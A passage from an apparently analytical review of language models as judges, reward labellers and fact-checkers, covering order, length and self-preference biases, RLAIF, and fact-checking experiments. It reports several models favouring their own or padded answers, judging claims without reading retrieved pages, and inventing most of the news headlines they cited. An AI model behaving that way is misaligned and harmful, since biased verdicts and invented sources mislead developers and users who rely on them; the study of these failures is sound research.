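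Newer models still have this problem. The eight models in the advertising experiment failed the swap test on an average of 31% of comparisons, and the most consistent one failed on 24%. The direction of the effect differs between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs and chose the second summary both times in 794 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash was inconsistent on 142 pairs and favoured the second summary less strongly.

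A developer can run every pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Running each pair once in a random order takes half as many runs, and the effect of order averages out over many pairs. This works for comparing two chatbots, but it leaves many individual labels wrong, which is a problem when training a reward model on them.

It's less clear how much order affects people. Wu and Aji found that experts favoured the second answer, but describe crowd workers inconsistently, as almost unbiased in one place and as clearly favouring the first answer in another. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. They also gave the first answers higher scores when they rated each answer separately, so those answers were probably just better.

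### Length

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased version before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

A longer answer may be better because it contains more useful information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) therefore tests preferences for padding and completeness separately, using some pairs where the longer answer only adds padding and others where the shorter one omits some of the content. Three of the five models favoured padding, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude slightly disfavoured it, at −0.12. These four models chose the complete answer over the shortened one 88% to 100% of the time, so even those that favoured padding could detect missing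 content.

Some reward models have the opposite bias and favour concise answers. In a test on school-level maths problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model from AllenAI picked the correct solution 81% of the time when it was the concise one, but only 56% when it was the wordy one. Another model, DeBERTa, favoured wordy solutions, with figures of 50% and 84%. A developer who penalises length without first checking which bias the reward model has could therefore make the bias worse.

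Researchers can also correct for length after the comparison. They fit a regression that predicts which answer wins, partly from the difference in length, and then calculate the win rate as if the lengths were equal. This correction makes it harder to raise a benchmark score by writing longer answers, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) notes that it brings model-judged rankings closer to those from human votes.

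All four kinds of rater in Wu and Aji's experiment, both human and model, favoured longer answers, GPT-4 the most and the experts the least. This is partly because the instructions listed level of detail among the criteria.

### A model's own text

Early evidence that models favour their own answers was weak. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude v1's was 25% higher when Claude judged. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that their data were too limited and the differences too small to tell whether the effect was real. A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better.

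Later researchers dealt with this by looking only at questions where the model's own answer was worse, and counting it as bias if the model still chose that answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this method. A model that gets a question wrong often can't recognise the right answer either, so it may choose its own wrong answer through ignorance. They therefore replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the original model to judge again.

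On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer over a right one with a probability of 62%. When its answer was replaced with another model's wrong answer, the probability was still about 43%. The 19-point difference could be favouritism towards its own answers. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer with a probability of 36%, but the difference from the same control was only 0.3 points. Across all the experiments, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect. The remainder was larger for the biggest Qwen models and on some tasks, so the bias may be real but much smaller than earlier studies suggested.

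Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Kimi K2.6 gave its own choices 4.88 on average and the others' 3.79, but almost every other model also rated Kimi's choices highly. The researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each model was, and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same scores. The remaining models preferred their own choices by an average of 0.003 points.

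Labels had a much larger effect. When Chae and colleagues told the models that a set of story elements was "your own selection", the average score was about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 when they attributed it to "another language model". Whether the label was true made almost no difference. A developer can avoid this effect by not telling the rater who wrote what.

#### Machine-written text in general

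These experiments compare one model's output with another's, so they wouldn't detect a shared preference for machine-written text over human writing. *LitReview Arena* (2026) provides some evidence of such a preference. Experts ranked human-written literature reviews first. A Qwen model's judgements of overall usefulness gave human reviews an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 310, compared with 2490 for reviews by GPT-5.2. The same model agreed moderately well with experts on which reviews covered the right papers, with a correlation of 0.55.

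In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 also preferred model-written sections of academic papers to sections by human experts in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. This test assumes that the human sections were better. The researchers then adjusted the scoring criteria until human writing scored higher, and it also scored higher on papers they hadn't used for the adjustment. The new criteria can therefore separate human from machine text, but they could do so without measuring quality.

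Ordinary raters may share this preference. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports that crowd workers preferred model outputs to the datasets' reference texts. If ordinary raters do generally prefer machine text, a model trained to predict crowd workers' choices would be accurate when it favoured such text, but experts would still object.

### When people reward style over accuracy

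Human preference labels aren't a reliable guide to which answer is true. In Wu and Aji's experiment, one false answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The table shows the Elo ratings for four of the 12 kinds of answer:

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
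| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

A lead of R points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−R/400)), with a tie counted as half a win. The long correct answer therefore has an expected win rate over the one with major errors of 59% among crowd workers, 83% among experts and 97% with GPT-4 as the judge. Among crowd workers, even the long false answer has an expected win rate of 58% over the short correct one.

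GPT-4 was therefore better than the people at penalising falsehoods, but it penalised bad grammar even more heavily. It would be expected to choose an answer with major factual errors over an ungrammatical correct one 63% of the time, while the experts would be expected to choose the correct one 78% of the time. The experts judged only 200 pairs, so their figures are less certain.

Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. One group of crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group scored the same texts for overall quality. In a regression, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less.

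Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers also missed more factual errors when answers were assertive. The researchers told models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way, and compared the workers' error labels with their own. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though this may be because better answers sound more confident.

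A model that disagrees with crowd workers about a confident false answer may thus be the better rater.

### The average rater and a particular person

Predicting what the average person prefers is easier than predicting what a particular person prefers, and common measures of agreement can hide the difference. Suppose 100 people compare many pairs of answers, and each pair has one short and one detailed answer. Seventy people always prefer the detailed answer and 30 always prefer the short one. A model that always picks the detailed answer matches the majority on every pair. It also agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two people agree only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The model therefore scores better than a human rater on these measures, even though it is always wrong about what 30 of the people prefer.

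The same figures would appear if all 100 people had identical tastes and each had a 70% chance of choosing the detailed answer. The model would then remove only noise. To distinguish this case from a real minority, researchers need several labels from each person and a record of who gave which. If the minority is real, a person's earlier choices will predict their later ones.

How often a model agrees with the majority also isn't comparable with how often two people agree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed 56% of the time. If the majority were the same size for every pair of arguments, 56% agreement would mean that it included about 67% of people. The model would then agree with a random person 0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33 = 57% of the time, barely more often than another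 person would.

#### Do people really differ?

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked chatbots separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. The users' own rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 under one common ranking method and 0.43 under Elo ratings. This large gap suggests that much of the apparent difference between users is noise, since one person's votes provide little information about many chatbots.

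Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) have better evidence in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* because they compared large groups. They asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to talk to two of 28 chatbots at a time and choose the better one. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

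#### Groups that models miss

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whether models reproduce such differences, but used ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness rather than choices between AI answers. It compared the spread of ratings that 23 open models predicted with the actual spread in each group. When the models had no information about the rater, their predictions came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the models' match with White raters and their match with Black raters was 0.089 for models without instruction training and 0.047 for models with it.

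Telling the model who to imitate didn't fix this. It moved predictions closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. The model may be substituting a stereotype for the group's range of opinion. In one example, four women rated an angry comment about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one put it in the middle and one found it very offensive. When the prompt described the rater as a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Four people are too few to represent women in general, but the example shows how a group label can make a model too certain.

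#### Predicting one person's choices

A rater's previous labels or stated values tend to predict her judgements better than demographics do, according to earlier research cited by Occhipinti and colleagues. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), the prompt contains examples of one person's earlier choices, her reasons and a record of how she used the interface. The model first predicts whether she has a preference between two new answers and, if so, predicts which one she prefers.

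Short descriptions of a person often contain too little information to predict that person's choices. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models such descriptions and found that the models' predictions had low and inconsistent agreement with people's actual choices. Agreement on two-way choices rose above 80% when they kept only predictions with high stated confidence. Other people guessing from the same descriptions did about as well as the model overall, so the descriptions were probably a major reason for the low agreement.

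Developers can also build personal differences into the reward model. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe work by Poddar and colleagues (2024), whose reward models infer the type of user and outperformed earlier approaches by 10% to 25%. This requires training data that record who made each choice. With ordinary preference data, the reward model learns that detailed answers win 70% of the time, even if the human labels are accurate. A chatbot trained to get the highest score will then write detailed answers for everyone, including the 30 people who like short ones.

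### Training on model feedback

Reward models can learn from any set of choices, so developers can replace human labels with a language model's and leave the rest of the training unchanged. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does.

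#### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human annotators with a model only for judging which answer was less harmful. The model made about 183,000 of these comparisons. They kept about 135,000 human comparisons of which answer was more helpful.

They first had a chatbot criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers according to written principles, then trained it on the rewrites. The new chatbot then wrote two answers to each harmful request. Another model read the request, both answers and one of the principles, and its probabilities for choosing each answer became the label. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and the human ones, then used it to train the chatbot further.

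Crowd workers judged the result less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than chatbots trained on human labels for both qualities. But the researchers had told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the workers who labelled the earlier training data had often rewarded evasive answers. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from clearer rules about evasiveness, which human labellers could also have followed.

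#### RLAIF against human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison. They trained the same starting model once with human preference labels and once with labels from PaLM 2, a Google model, and then asked people to judge the outputs:

| | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the starting model | 73% | 71% |
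| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Share of answers to risky prompts judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

When people compared summaries from a model trained on human labels with summaries from one trained on a language model's labels, they preferred each half the time. On risky prompts, the starting model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. Training on either kind of label raised that rate, and the language model's labels raised it more.

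#### Mixing human and model labels

Human labels may be worth paying for on only some comparisons. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, collected both human and model labels for 10,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two and used the results to predict which mixture would work best. Reward models trained on the chosen mixture scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench, a standard test, than those trained on only one kind of label. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

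*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes combining human and model annotation on a much larger scale. People carefully checked a relatively small set of comparisons, which models used as a guide to filter and relabel the rest. The final reward models learned from 26 million pairs, far too many for people to have checked one by one.

Adding human labels can also correct bias in the model labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human and model labels as coming from two different sets of preferences, and defines bias as any difference between them. This method resembles prediction-powered inference and has the same limitation, that human choices count as correct by definition. If the people who label the small human sample favor confident but wrong answers, the correction will put that preference back into the training data.

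Model feedback can work without new human comparisons if the grading criteria are good enough. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* extracted criteria for research plans from published papers and trained a Qwen model to satisfy them, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of the machine-learning research goals they considered. The criteria still drew on human expertise from the papers, so the result doesn't show that a model can grade well without it.

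### What a win rate proves about the labels

Under the strictest standard for replacement, swapping the labels must leave the final result unchanged, and a win rate judged by people tests this directly. Lee and colleagues' summaries nearly pass. For those raters and that task, a developer could have used the cheaper AI labels and trained a model whose summaries people liked about as much on average.

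A 50% win rate doesn't show that the two sets of labels were alike. Two chatbots can each win half the time because they write nearly identical answers, or because each is much better on half of the prompts. The 50% could also be an average of 65% among younger raters and 35% among older ones.

Training on either kind of label may also make models too wordy. Lee and colleagues' two trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Adjusting for length lowered the win rates from 73% to 61% for human labels and from 71% to 59% for model labels, so more than half of each model's margin above 50% came from length. The two kinds of label still look equally good after the adjustment, but both look less effective.

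A win rate is an even weaker measure of accuracy. Petrova and colleagues' participants declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. People may easily choose a chatbot they like with little idea which one is more reliable. If they also miss confident errors, as Hosking and colleagues found, a chatbot could win more often by making false claims more assertively. Researchers have to check a chatbot's claims to find out whether training on the labels makes it accurate.

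The result is weaker still if a model judges the final comparison. Suppose a developer trains one chatbot on GPT-4's labels and another on human labels, then uses GPT-4 to compare them. The first chatbot was trained on GPT-4's preferences, so it could win even if people prefer the second.

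## Fact-checking experiments with and without evidence

A rater's fact-checking score depends on its evidence as well as its judgement. Researchers have tried to separate the two by giving models the same claims without evidence, with web search, or with documents chosen in advance. Evidence can raise accuracy greatly, but the largest gains came when it included a professional fact-checker's verdict on the same claim.

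### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's scale

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings. Their main comparison covers 6,137 claims from 2007 to 2024. The prompt gave the claim, the name of whoever made it and the definitions of the six labels:

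| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | 639 |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | 910 |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but omits important details or context | 907 |
| Mostly false | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | 929 |
| False | Not accurate | 1,931 |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | 821 |

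The last two labels differ only in whether PolitiFact's editors find the claim ridiculous, which is more a matter of taste than of fact. The models could also answer "not enough information".

The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which they calculated from precision and recall. For any one label, precision is the share of the model's uses of it that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them:

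F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the best run, the model's precision on "pants on fire" was 1.00, but it found 64% of those claims, so its F1 was 2 × 1.00 × 0.64 / 1.64 = 0.78. Macro F1 is the average of the six labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A rater who called every claim false would be right 31% of the time but have a macro F1 of 0.08.

Each model worked first from memory alone. Four of them also had versions with web search. In a third condition, the researchers used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the closest matches to the prompt. Their collection held about 24,500 summaries of PolitiFact articles, written by GPT-3.5. These are the macro F1 scores for nine of the models, with six summaries per claim:

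| Model | Memory only | Web search | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 | – |
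| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Answering from memory, GPT-4o got 27% of the ratings right, fewer than if it had always answered "false" (though some of its misses may have been abstentions). The models had probably seen many of PolitiFact's articles in training, but they evidently hadn't retained the exact ratings. GPT-4o mini also got only 27% right, so memorised verdicts probably didn't help it much in He and colleagues' substitution test, although that test used a three-point scale, which requires less precision.

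Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did only slightly better. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o by 0.12 and DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 0.06, but o3-mini gained almost nothing and Gemini's reasoning version did 0.03 worse. One would expect this if the models mainly lacked facts, because reasoning can't supply an unemployment figure that the model doesn't have.

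Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to GPT-4o mini's, while both Gemini models got slightly worse. But Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and the reasoning version never did. Both models probably retrieved little useful information, so their scores are poor evidence of how well Gemini can use search results.

More evidence didn't always improve the results. GPT-4o mini scored 0.89 with the summaries alone, but its search version scored 0.81 with the same summaries. The two versions may differ in other ways, but the open web results might have led the model to rely less on better evidence already in its prompt.

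### Copying a published verdict

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, not by how they reason over it. They report that the summaries improved macro F1 by 233% on average. That percentage is high partly because the starting scores were low, but a rise from 0.26 to 0.90 is still large.

Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The collection included the article about the claim being tested, and the retrieval program placed it among the six summaries 98% of the time, usually first. A model could get nearly full marks by finding the matching summary and copying the label. The experiment therefore tests whether models can match a claim to a published verdict, but barely tests whether they can weigh evidence on a claim that nobody has checked.

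GPT-4o didn't always copy the correct verdict when it was in the prompt. With nine summaries, the prompt included the matching one for 98% of the claims, but GPT-4o gave the right rating for only 86%, so it failed to report a verdict it had been given on at least 12%. Its precision was 0.97, so it was seldom wrong when it gave a rating, and most of the failures were probably abstentions. Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.44 with nine summaries, so access to the right information isn't sufficient for a small enough model.

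The models were also bad at detecting when the right summary was missing. DeVerna and colleagues checked whether the models answered "not enough information" for those claims and only those, and found low precision and recall. This matters more in practice than in the experiment, since a new claim has no matching summary.

Matching claims to existing verdicts is still useful because politicians repeat themselves. A website can recognise a repeated version of a debunked statement without a model that can investigate it afresh. But a developer who needs labels for new claims shouldn't expect a score of 0.90.

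#### How much of the search gain came from PolitiFact

Web search also led models to published verdicts. GPT-4o's search version linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, and two other fact-checking sites, FactCheck.org and Snopes, were among its most common sources. GPT-4o's accuracy was 27% from memory alone and 77% with search. If the search version had been right whenever it linked to the PolitiFact article and only 27% accurate otherwise, its overall accuracy would have been 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.27 = 61%. By this rough calculation, the PolitiFact article accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The rest could come from other fact-checkers, PolitiFact articles that the model read but didn't cite, or its own judgement of ordinary sources.

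Fontana and colleagues reached a similar result with open models. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025), the larger models judged claims accurately when they had the relevant fact-checking article, but other outside knowledge didn't improve their performance.

### Evidence without the verdict

A harder test takes the fact-checks away. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, ran a web search for each of 17,856 PolitiFact claims and kept up to ten results. They excluded well-known US fact-checking sites and any snippet with a word such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". They also merged "pants on fire" into "false", and then repeated the test with coarser labels. These are the macro F1 scores for Llama 3.3 70B, the best of their four models:

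| | Five labels | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Without evidence | 0.314 | 0.524 | 0.722 |
| With web evidence | 0.351 | 0.550 | 0.747 |

Evidence raised the five-label score by less than 0.04, whereas GPT-4o gained 0.50 from unrestricted search. This suggests that models can't do much with evidence unless somebody has already drawn the conclusion from it.

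I don't think the experiment supports such a strong reading, because the models were given little evidence. The researchers searched for each claim once, without refining the query, and gave the models only the short snippets from the results page. For 667 claims they found nothing. One of their examples is a claim in a *New York Times* editorial that a map from Sarah Palin's political committee had incited the shooting of the congresswoman Gabby Giffords. According to one snippet, the newspaper had issued a correction stating that no such link existed, which practically settles the matter. Another contained only Palin's testimony that she felt "mortified". A human fact-checker with ten such snippets would also struggle on many claims.

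Sahitaj and colleagues gave models less evidence than a fact-checker would use, while DeVerna and colleagues gave them the fact-checker's answer. The experiment missing between these two would give models the documents that PolitiFact's reporters worked from, such as budget tables and transcripts, but not the article or its rating.

The table also shows that much of the difficulty comes from the six-label scale. With two labels, Llama scored 0.72 without evidence, so its labels were often roughly right, but it couldn't distinguish "mostly true" from "half true". Macro F1 counts that error as heavily as labelling a true claim "pants on fire". Someone who only wants to flag false claims can expect better results than the six-label scores, but a historian tracking how often politicians exaggerate needs the finer distinctions.

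#### Judging the source

A model that searches for its own evidence also has to judge which pages are credible. Curated evidence removes that step, which may be a large part of the benefit. In *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation*, Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada compared GPT-4o mini's labels for web pages about health treatments with human labels. Depending on the prompt, kappa reached 0.59 for whether a page was useful and 0.50 for whether it supported the treatment, but it never exceeded 0.04 for credibility. Human raters don't agree especially well on credibility either, but the paper cites a median kappa of 0.44 between them.

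When the question was whether an ankle brace helps to heal Achilles tendinitis, for example, people gave low credibility to a page from a shop selling the brace, but the model rated it highly. The kappa may understate the model's performance, though. The model's average error on credibility was only about 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 2, which suggests that most labels matched and that one label was so common that chance agreement was high. Even so, a model that can't identify the few untrustworthy pages is a poor choice for selecting evidence.

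*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) reports that search results greatly reduced the number of claims that a model couldn't assess, but also led to more incorrect assessments. The models did better on national and international news than on local news. This is a problem because local claims are probably the ones that professional fact-checkers are least likely to have covered.

### Claims newer than the training data

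The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and nearly all the claims were older than the models. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that performance on breaking news may be worse. This is hard to test because a recent claim may be about an old fact. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checks from the last quarter of 2025 and found that models could settle some of them using material published before the models' training ended, typically because the claim concerned a historical event or an established policy.

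*CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, used 70 claims from before the end of GPT-4o's training data and 70 from after it. GPT-4o alone got 78% of the older claims right and 71% of the newer ones, a difference of about five claims, which is too few to prove much. People who used GPT-4o were more accurate than GPT-4o alone, and did better still when it could search the web. Across four levels of education, web search raised their accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points on the older claims and by 1.6 to 6.3 points on the newer ones. The larger gains on newer claims make sense because the model's training data contained less about recent events.

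Another system, a fact-checker built on Llama 3.3 70B, did much worse. *CAAFC* (2026) tested it on claims published after the model's release (196 according to the text, 245 according to the results table), half of which were false. Although the system had retrieved evidence, its accuracy was only 54%. It caught 18% of the false claims and called about 86% of all claims factual. The paper attributes this to the model relying on the retrieved evidence and not on its memory. If so, either the evidence was poor or the model too readily read it as support.

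#### Retrieved but unread

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) ran the best test of newer models in *Retrieved but Not Read*. To avoid the problem of old facts in new claims, they collected 225 facts that had changed after February 2026, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. Each fact has an outdated value and a current one, so they could tell whether a wrong answer came from outdated knowledge.

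Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of open questions about these facts correctly. With search, it and six configurations of open models answered 86% to 95% correctly, excluding questions they declined to answer. When the models judged whether a statement was accurate, search raised their accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points.

The remaining errors often occurred because Luna did not read the pages it found. In one case, it checked the claim that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and judged the claim true, citing an old article on PayPal's website. In ordinary use, Luna relied on search snippets alone in 54% of the cases where it searched.

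Across all seven configurations, answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. This comparison alone doesn't prove that reading helps, because models may skip the page more often on some kinds of question. Walters and colleagues therefore put the right page directly into the prompt for 50 claims about sport:

| Model | Endorsed the outdated claim when it had to find the page | Endorsed it when the page was in the prompt |
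|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

For the first two models, this is good support for the view that access is the main limitation. It is better support than the PolitiFact summaries provide, because an encyclopedia page about a footballer contains no verdict on the claim. But when given the answer, Qwen3-8B still endorsed half as many outdated claims as before.

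To find the cause, the researchers estimated which answer ranked higher at each of the layers through which a language model processes text. The prompt included a footballer's current page and a false statement that he still played for his old club. When Qwen3-8B wrongly named the old club, the new one had usually ranked higher in some of the later layers, and the old one overtook it only near the end. So the page affected the model's processing, but not enough to prevent the outdated answer. When Gemma made the same mistake, the old club ranked higher throughout. These are correlations, as the researchers didn't intervene in the layers to see whether the answer would change.

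These facts are also easier to check than most political claims. A footballer's club is in the first line of his page, but whether a senator's summary of a budget bill is "half true" can be looked up only if a fact-checker has written about it. The results show that current models can look up a recent fact quite reliably, but not how well they can judge a misleading statement about it.

### Comparisons with crowd workers

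The decision to replace crowd workers depends less on whether a model matches PolitiFact than on whether it does so better than they do. *A Comparative Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Crowdsourcing for Fact-Checking* (Bombassei De Bona, La Barbera and colleagues, 2025) directly compared crowdsourced labels with those of models given a retrieval system. The models were very good at spotting clear misinformation, but people were better at subtler distinctions. DeVerna and colleagues report that the models' macro F1 ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 on 228 PolitiFact claims. The models included Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which were already old at the time, so the comparison probably understates what a current model could do.

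The models did better on newer statements, the opposite of what one would expect if they had relied on memory. A retrieval system may find more on the web about newer claims.

People find PolitiFact's scale hard too. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Wright and colleagues, 2025), US crowd workers rated 120 statements, 20 for each label, with at least ten web pages available for each statement. An individual worker chose PolitiFact's label 31% of the time, and the most common label among five workers matched it 42% of the time.

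The crowd's accuracy can be roughly compared with the models' macro recall, the average recall over the six labels. This is the accuracy a model would have if every label were equally common, as they were for the crowd. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, macro recall was 25% for GPT-4o and 37% for o1 from memory, and 74% for GPT-4o with web search. The comparison is rough because the claims were different, but it suggests that a good model from early 2025 working from memory was about as accurate as one crowd worker with ten web pages, and less accurate than a vote of five workers. GPT-4o with search was much more accurate than both, though often because it had found PolitiFact's article.

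#### Summaries for human raters

A model can also help people without replacing them. Roitero and colleagues gave half of their 200 workers the full web pages and gave the other half summaries of those pages written by Llama 3 8B. Both groups first saw a list of titles and snippets, as on a search engine, and then clicked through to the page or its summary.

| | Full pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
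| Accuracy of one worker | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average error, in levels | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Accuracy of the most common label | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Hours for 600 judgements | 23.7 | 20.5 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error runs from −0.17 to 0.11 levels. A researcher who had decided beforehand to ignore differences of up to 0.2 levels could therefore call the two conditions equivalent for individual judgements. The most common label was slightly less accurate with summaries, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

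Workers with summaries could make only about 15% more judgements in the same time. The paper's conclusion describes the gain as "nearly double", which is inconsistent with its own figures. The gain may be small partly because workers read so little anyway, as about 85% of them in each group opened only one link per statement.

Workers with summaries also agreed with each other more, a statistically significant difference, but they weren't more accurate. A summary may lead everyone to notice the same points, including the wrong ones. If the summary leaves out a crucial qualification, every worker who reads it will miss that qualification, and asking more workers won't help. A researcher who measured quality only by agreement would have concluded that the summaries improved the labels.

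### The political leaning of cited sources

Choosing evidence for a political claim can also introduce political bias. DeVerna and colleagues used reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, to rate the websites that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini cited. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, nearly 99% of the sources counted as generally credible. The researchers measured political leaning on a scale from −1, for sites that only Democrats shared on Twitter, to +1, for sites that only Republicans shared. The sources leaned left, and the most common score was −0.3, which is also PolitiFact's score. They still leaned left when the researchers removed PolitiFact from the data.

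The cause could be the model, the search engine or the supply of reliable sources. The score is also based on who shares a site, not on what the site publishes. If Democrats share more articles from accurate sources, a model that selects sources only for accuracy will appear to lean left.

A left-leaning list of sources doesn't prove that the labels are biased. Researchers could test for bias by taking claims by Democrats and Republicans with the same PolitiFact rating and checking whether the model is harsher on one side. This test would still assume that PolitiFact's ratings are correct, so it wouldn't reassure a critic who thinks its editors are unfair to Republicans. That critic would need the model to be compared with ratings from fact-checkers of more than one political leaning.

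Models can also favour left-leaning sources when they cite news without looking it up. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) told three small models from 2024 whether each of 12 political statements was true. They then asked the models to support or refute each statement with headlines from ten named outlets, of which four were on the left, three in the centre and three on the right. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly cited the left-leaning outlets, while Gemini 1.5 Flash hardly named any of the ten. The models worked from prompts alone, and most of the headlines were invented. The researchers found nothing similar to 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 citations. A developer who asks a model to justify its truthfulness labels should therefore check that the sources exist before checking them for political bias.

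### Checking long answers claim by claim

A chatbot's answer usually contains several claims, some of which may be false. Automated checkers such as SAFE therefore split the answer into claims and search for evidence on each. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a Japanese test for this kind of checking. They collected 170 answers from 11 models to 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on social media, then split the answers into 1,913 claims.

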